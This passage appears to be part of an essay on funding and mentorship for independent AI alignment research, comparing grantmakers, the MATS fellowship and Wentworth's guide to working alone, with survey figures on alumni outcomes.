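Individuals can apply to the new fund at any time, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. Its staff especially want to help founders, because they think the field already has many ways to train people and too few organisations to employ them. A researcher who only wants a year's salary is eligible, but isn't the kind of applicant they most want. The fund started with about $1 million, enough for around 27 grants at the LTFF's average size in 2022 and early 2023. At launch it had no acceptance rate to report, and its staff did not want to promise a response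 time until they could meet it.

Habryka now runs a different kind of scheme, a platform he describes in *Lightcone Commons* (2026). Donors can choose projects themselves or follow evaluators whose judgement they trust, and the software splits the cost of a project among the donors who want it. Nobody can block a grant that someone else wants to make, so an applicant needs to convince only one evaluator with enough money behind them. Evaluators can also recommend people who never applied, so good public writing might still attract money.

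The application asks what people are working on, what they would do with the money, who is involved and some practical details. Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* says individuals are welcome. If their work counts as charitable, the platform provides fiscal sponsorship, in which an existing charity takes legal responsibility for the grant. Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million, and Lightcone Commons had decided on the grants by November.

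People who are still learning can also apply to Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a large grantmaker whose *Career development and transition funding* pays for independent study and career exploration. Its examples include a physics PhD who spends six months studying machine learning and doing interpretability projects, and a professor who takes a year's sabbatical to look for ways to contribute. One past grant covered the living expenses of Bryce Cai, a former startup founder who wanted to move into technical AI safety. The funding suits someone doing the kind of trial that Wentworth recommended, but applicants must explain how the trial will lead to a career. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* describes a separate programme that also accepts individuals but is not mainly for research.

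Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers money, computing power and a desk in San Francisco or Berlin. The institute strongly prefers people who will spend time there, and considers requests for money alone only in exceptional cases. It also wants projects that use AI as their main tool, so the program would be a poor fit for someone working out the mathematics of agency at home.

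| Funder | What it mainly supports | Usual grant | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA Funds | New projects by individuals or organisations | $10,000 to $150,000 | No figure at launch |
| *Lightcone Commons* | Whatever its donors choose | Depends on the donors | About two months after a quarterly deadline |
| Coefficient Giving | Study and career changes | Depends on the applicant's budget | Six weeks, as a target |
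| Foresight Institute | AI-based projects, preferably at its offices | $30,000 to $100,000 | About three months after the deadline |

Some grants for safety research provide no income. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for training models further. A researcher could use the credits to test whether safeguards survive later training, for example.

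The guide's recommendation of the LTFF and its promise of a decision in about a month are now obsolete. Its general claim that the field has money is easier to defend, though the funding sources are less independent than the table suggests. Coefficient Giving has distributed over a billion dollars for Dustin Moskovitz, and he and Jaan Tallinn were among the biggest donors in the first Lightcone Commons round. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that both men's wealth depends heavily on AI. If AI companies lost most of their value, several funders might have to cut back at once.

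The longer wait also means a newcomer needs more savings. In 2021, someone who spent 16 weeks on a trial and then applied to the LTFF could expect an answer less than five months after starting. On Lightcone Commons, someone who does the same trial and just misses a deadline waits about five more months for an answer, or nearly nine in total, and the money can take another month to arrive. Habryka hopes that in future rounds, people with budgets for immediate grants will pay most successful applicants at least part of their money within two weeks. Until that happens, a newcomer with only a few months of savings would do better to keep a job or ask Coefficient Giving to pay for the trial.

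## Working alone or with a mentor, and the guide's influence

People who advise newcomers have been sending them Wentworth's guide for years. When LessWrong's users reviewed the site's 2021 posts, about a year after he published *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, one reviewer had already linked several people to it and expected to keep doing so. The reviewer thought it was most useful for conceptual work, which has less of a standard path than experimental work, and for people who live far from the main research hubs. The reviewer also wrote that seeing even one person get paid for such work made the idea "feel much more real".

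A second reviewer called the guide a good introduction to Wentworth's worldview, but wanted to hear from someone who had become an independent researcher because of it, or from a grantmaker or senior researcher who had seen it influence people. Neither reviewer said the guide had led them into independent research, and such testimony is hard to find.

Most of the evidence of the guide's reach is therefore links to it. At least four career guides and the announcement of Refine, an incubator for conceptual alignment research, linked to it in 2022. A forum comment linked to it as late as February 2026. These links show that people thought the guide was worth reading, but not how many readers took its advice.

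Announcements for four MATS cohorts, from April 2023 to March 2025, also link to the guide. The link is most likely in a passage that argues against working alone. In *Apply to MATS 7.0!* (2024), Ryan Kidd of MATS contrasts "pursuing independent research remotely" with joining a community, where people can easily find collaborators and learn about other agendas. MATS (2025) used the same passage for its next cohort. The link could instead be where Kidd's post mentions alumni who went on to do independent research with grants. Either way, the link doesn't make the guide part of the MATS curriculum.

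### The case for a mentor

MATS applicants apply to a particular mentor, who reviews their application. In the 2025 programme, participants spent ten weeks on a project and met their mentor for at least an hour a week. They also had a research manager to help when they got stuck, two or three seminars or workshops a week, and a shared office and housing. Each participant had to write a plan explaining a threat from AI and how the project would reduce it, which amounts to answering the Hamming questions by a deadline.

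The programme has since grown, and MATS (2026) now runs three fellowships a year. Its first autumn cohort received $5,000 a month for living expenses and $8,000 a month for computing. MATS says about three quarters of participants continue past ten weeks into an extension of six to twelve months, which it now funds. In 2024 the extension lasted four months, and participants usually needed outside funding to join it.

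Kidd argues that producing a researcher takes a long time and that many people drop out along the way. He thinks it often requires an apprenticeship because some of what experienced researchers know is hard to put into words, but few of them are available to teach it. He also says that MATS accepts about 15% of applicants, and that many of those it rejects are very capable people for whom independent research is a worse option. If he is right, some people work alone because they could not get a mentor.

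Other participants may matter as much as the mentor. In a 2024 survey by MATS, 82% of alumni called their peers either the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, compared with 72% for mentorship. One reason is that peers know about unpublished work. A participant from a country with very few AI safety researchers writes in *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice* that people at MATS steered them away from two good ideas that other researchers were already pursuing.

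The guide suggests public writing as a substitute for a mentor's feedback, but experienced researchers can't read every post, and explaining what is wrong with one takes a lot of work. An unknown author can't easily tell whether a post got no response because the idea is bad, somebody is already working on it, or nobody read it. Messaging a researcher directly can help, but unlike a mentor, that researcher hasn't agreed to answer.

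Working alone can also be unpleasant. One person in the 2024 survey called it "incredibly grueling and lonesome" and said the connections they made at MATS had helped enormously. Another had tried living on short grants and found it too stressful.

Some people who do independent research find the community's admiration for it odd. One, who had left a job and spent six months learning the necessary skills, thought it was weird to expect people to be productive on their own. After hearing how few mentors there were, this researcher had taken some pride in not needing one, but suspected that most people got more done in organisations or groups. To make up for the lack of colleagues, the researcher imagined an engineer, a scientist, a manager and an outsider, wrote up meetings between them, and sometimes had GPT-4 play the parts.

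*An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers* (2023) also argues that independent researchers need to be unusually good at the philosophy and methods of science. Someone who joins a team with a clear agenda can leave much of the strategy to its leaders, while an independent researcher has to decide which problems matter and what would count as evidence. Researchers at AI companies can also correct some mistakes by running experiments, which independent researchers often can't afford. The letter recommends that MATS teach these subjects directly, because students usually learn them from their supervisors over several years and MATS participants have only a few months.

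MATS replied by describing workshops on research strategy that it had run the previous winter. Some of the methods it listed, such as imagining how to solve a problem with unlimited computing power, resemble Wentworth's exercises. Another commenter objected to much of the letter, including its criticism of machine learning courses, and said that engineering teaches people to think concretely and lets them test ideas quickly. Nobody in the exchange disputed that independent researchers have more decisions to make for themselves, which gives beginners more chances to make mistakes that nobody will point out.

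### Whether mentors narrow the field

Wentworth's main reason for working independently was that people who join an agenda take on its frames. Mentors can pass frames on both when they choose participants and when they supervise projects. One alumnus said in the 2024 survey that the most valuable part of MATS was "rapidly internalizing the world-models of experienced alignment researchers". Someone who learns this way will avoid many beginners' mistakes, but may stop seeing the problems that their mentor overlooks.

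Kidd (2023), in *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, takes the worry seriously. MATS tells participants to "download but don't defer", meaning they should learn how their mentor sees the field without assuming the mentor is right. It invites speakers who disagree with each other and tries to house people with different mentors together. Participants also spend far more time with their peers than with their mentors, and several have changed mentors when their interests diverged.

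These precautions are sensible, and the changes of mentor show that participants could act on a disagreement. But Kidd doesn't measure how much participants defer, and some deference may happen before they arrive. They choose from the mentors on offer, so even someone who often argues with their mentor is usually arguing about a subject the mentor chose.

The mix of mentors can affect a whole cohort in this way. In late 2025, a former participant recalled that between a third and a half of the fifth cohort's projects were in mechanistic interpretability. This person thought the field would be meaningfully worse off if MATS had kept sending strong engineers who lacked the skills to judge the usefulness of that area into it. MATS later moved away from mechanistic interpretability, so the programme can correct an imbalance.

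The comment was part of a discussion that Simon Lermen started in *Simon Lermen's Shortform*. Lermen, who had taken part in the fourth and eighth cohorts, quoted Oliver Habryka's complaint that half the people finishing MATS could not really say why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Lermen thought this was somewhat true, though most of the people he had met were very concerned about the risk. He suggested testing applicants on basic arguments about alignment without access to the internet or an AI model.

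One commenter replied that people can do excellent work, such as building research tools, without believing in the danger. The commenter also said that most senior researchers have more good ideas than they can carry out, so the field now needs technical skill more than skill at comparing strategies. Another disagreed, saying that the field still lacks ideas likely to solve alignment. Lermen added that AI can now do much of the implementation, which makes judgement about what to implement more valuable.

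This disagreement matters a great deal to Wentworth's argument. If the field is mainly short of people to carry out good ideas, a newcomer should find a mentor who has a list of them. If it is short of ideas, sending most newcomers to work on the projects of a few dozen mentors has a real drawback. One commenter used "good idea" to mean a project worth doing, and the other used it to mean something that might solve the whole problem, so the field could easily have too many of the first kind and too few of the second.

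Another commenter suggested that the early cohorts, whom MATS selected more for interest in a niche subject, were slightly worse on average than later ones but more varied, so they produced more of the very best researchers. The commenter described this as about 80% armchair reasoning. If someone could show it was true, it would be a good reason to keep some routes open for unusual people.

### What happened to MATS alumni

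MATS has published several sets of figures about its alumni. Its 2024 survey covered alumni of the first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 46% of them replied. MATS separately followed participants in the spring 2024 extension. In 2025, it published figures for everyone who had finished before that year. Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* uses the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships, 218 of whom had been at MATS.

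| Group | Number of people | Working on AI safety | Independent research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alumni who answered the 2024 survey | 72 | 78% | 29% |
| Spring 2024 extension, as of December 2024 | 36 | 61% full time | 33% |
| Alumni who finished before 2025 | Not given | 80% | Not given |
| Alumni of nine fellowships | 647 | About 80% | Not given |

The 2024 survey suggests that MATS is often a route into independent research rather than an alternative to it. About 21 of the 72 people who replied were doing alignment research independently, while 49% had a job or internship in the field. The independent researchers had learned from a mentor before working alone, an order the guide hardly considers. The survey does not show how many of them were pursuing their own agenda, as Wentworth's definition requires, and how many were continuing a project begun with their mentor.

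Some independent researchers may also have been waiting for a paid job after a fellowship. In the spring 2024 extension, a third of the participants were doing independent research by December, while 6% were working at technical safety organisations. Another 22% were studying for a PhD, and 17% had not found employment.

A smaller group started organisations. MATS says that 10% of the alumni who finished before 2025 had co-founded an AI safety or security start-up that was still active. One alumnus said in the 2024 survey that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and similar behaviour, would not exist without MATS. Someone from Timaeus, another research organisation, however, thought that something like its agenda would probably have appeared without MATS, but more than a year later.

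These figures don't measure how much difference the programme made, because MATS selects people who already have technical ability and want to work on AI safety. In 2023, Kidd wrote that the typical participant was a master's or PhD student and that most would probably have ended up working in AI regardless. It is encouraging that 80% of participants later work on AI safety, but many of them might have done so without a mentor.

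The surveys also reach some alumni more easily than others. According to an analysis of a later survey by MATS, its respondents are "heavily skewed toward engaged/successful alumni", and the same could be true of the 2024 survey. On the extreme assumption that none of the people who ignored the 2024 survey were working on alignment, the true share would be about 36% instead of 78%. Clay's larger dataset has a similar problem, because it leaves out anyone who did not mention their fellowship on LinkedIn. Clay also decided quickly, without a formal definition, who counted as working on AI safety, and asks readers to treat the result as a rough indication.

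No comparable figures exist for people who started alone, because nobody has a list of everyone who read the guide, saved some money and tried. Those who gave up after six months may have left only a few forum posts. The best comparison would probably be between people MATS narrowly accepted and people it narrowly rejected. Until someone follows both groups, the figures can't show whether having a mentor improves a newcomer's prospects or whether mentors are good at picking people who would do well anyway.

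### The theory of agency in fellowships

Whether to work with a mentor or alone depends partly on whether the subject has any mentors, and the theory of agency has fewer than it used to. In Lermen's discussion, one commenter counted six mentors in an early MATS cohort who worked on roughly this subject, including Wentworth and Vanessa Kosoy. The latest cohort had five mentors under the heading "Agency", but two worked on AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks) and one mostly on AI consciousness and welfare. Only the other two were trying to work out the principles of agency, even though MATS had more mentors overall than in the early cohort.

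Around the summer of 2023, MATS described itself as mainly a programme for "prosaic" alignment, which deals with AI systems built in much the same way as current ones. It thought projects that often "touch reality" had the highest expected value. It also supported more speculative work, including the theory of agency, partly as a hedge and partly because such work might lead to a new paradigm.

Theory still had a small place in 2026. MATS's *Stream overview* for that winter marks at least two research streams as "Theory" and a larger number as "Empirical", though a theory stream need not be about agency. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* estimates that most teams across fellowships do empirical work. One commenter in Lermen's discussion said that mentors increasingly want to do empirical work themselves, and MATS largely lets mentors decide whom to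 take.

Wentworth's advice is therefore more useful to someone who wants to study agency than to someone who wants to run experiments on language models. People who want to run experiments can apply to dozens of mentors, while someone studying agency may find only two suitable mentors, neither of whom has a place. Working alone is still hard, though, and a theorist without a mentor has to find other people to read their proofs.

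MATS's Residency, a newer programme, might suit such a person better. MATS (2026) announced it in August, and it supports researchers for 6 to 24 months. MATS's *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk* explains that applicants propose the work they think matters most, and that residents get access to advisers from AI companies and government institutes. The subjects it lists include making AI agents, and systems of many agents, safe "from first principles". Residents would have much of the freedom that Wentworth values without having to find their own colleagues. Applications for the first intake closed on 31 October, so it is too early to know how many theorists will get in.

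Wentworth's influence as a mentor is in some ways easier to document than his guide's. In 2024, Kidd listed "formalizing natural abstractions" among the research agendas that MATS participants had helped develop. That agenda is Wentworth's own, so by his account of frames, he drew some newcomers into his research direction even though he urged them to set their own.

Wentworth now works with a collaborator, David Lorell. They describe their research in *The Plan*, which includes nothing about training newcomers. They are looking for the next step after natural latents in two ways. They study physical systems to learn what makes some descriptions of them better than others, and they train several kinds of neural network on real-world data, such as video, to check whether the networks all come to represent the same things. If there is little time before AI becomes very powerful, they expect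 to hand some of the work to AI systems, but they think people will still need to understand the subject well enough to tell real progress from "slop". Wentworth and Lorell still choose their own problems, which is the kind of independence that mattered most to Wentworth in 2021, and each has a colleague who can tell him when he is wrong.
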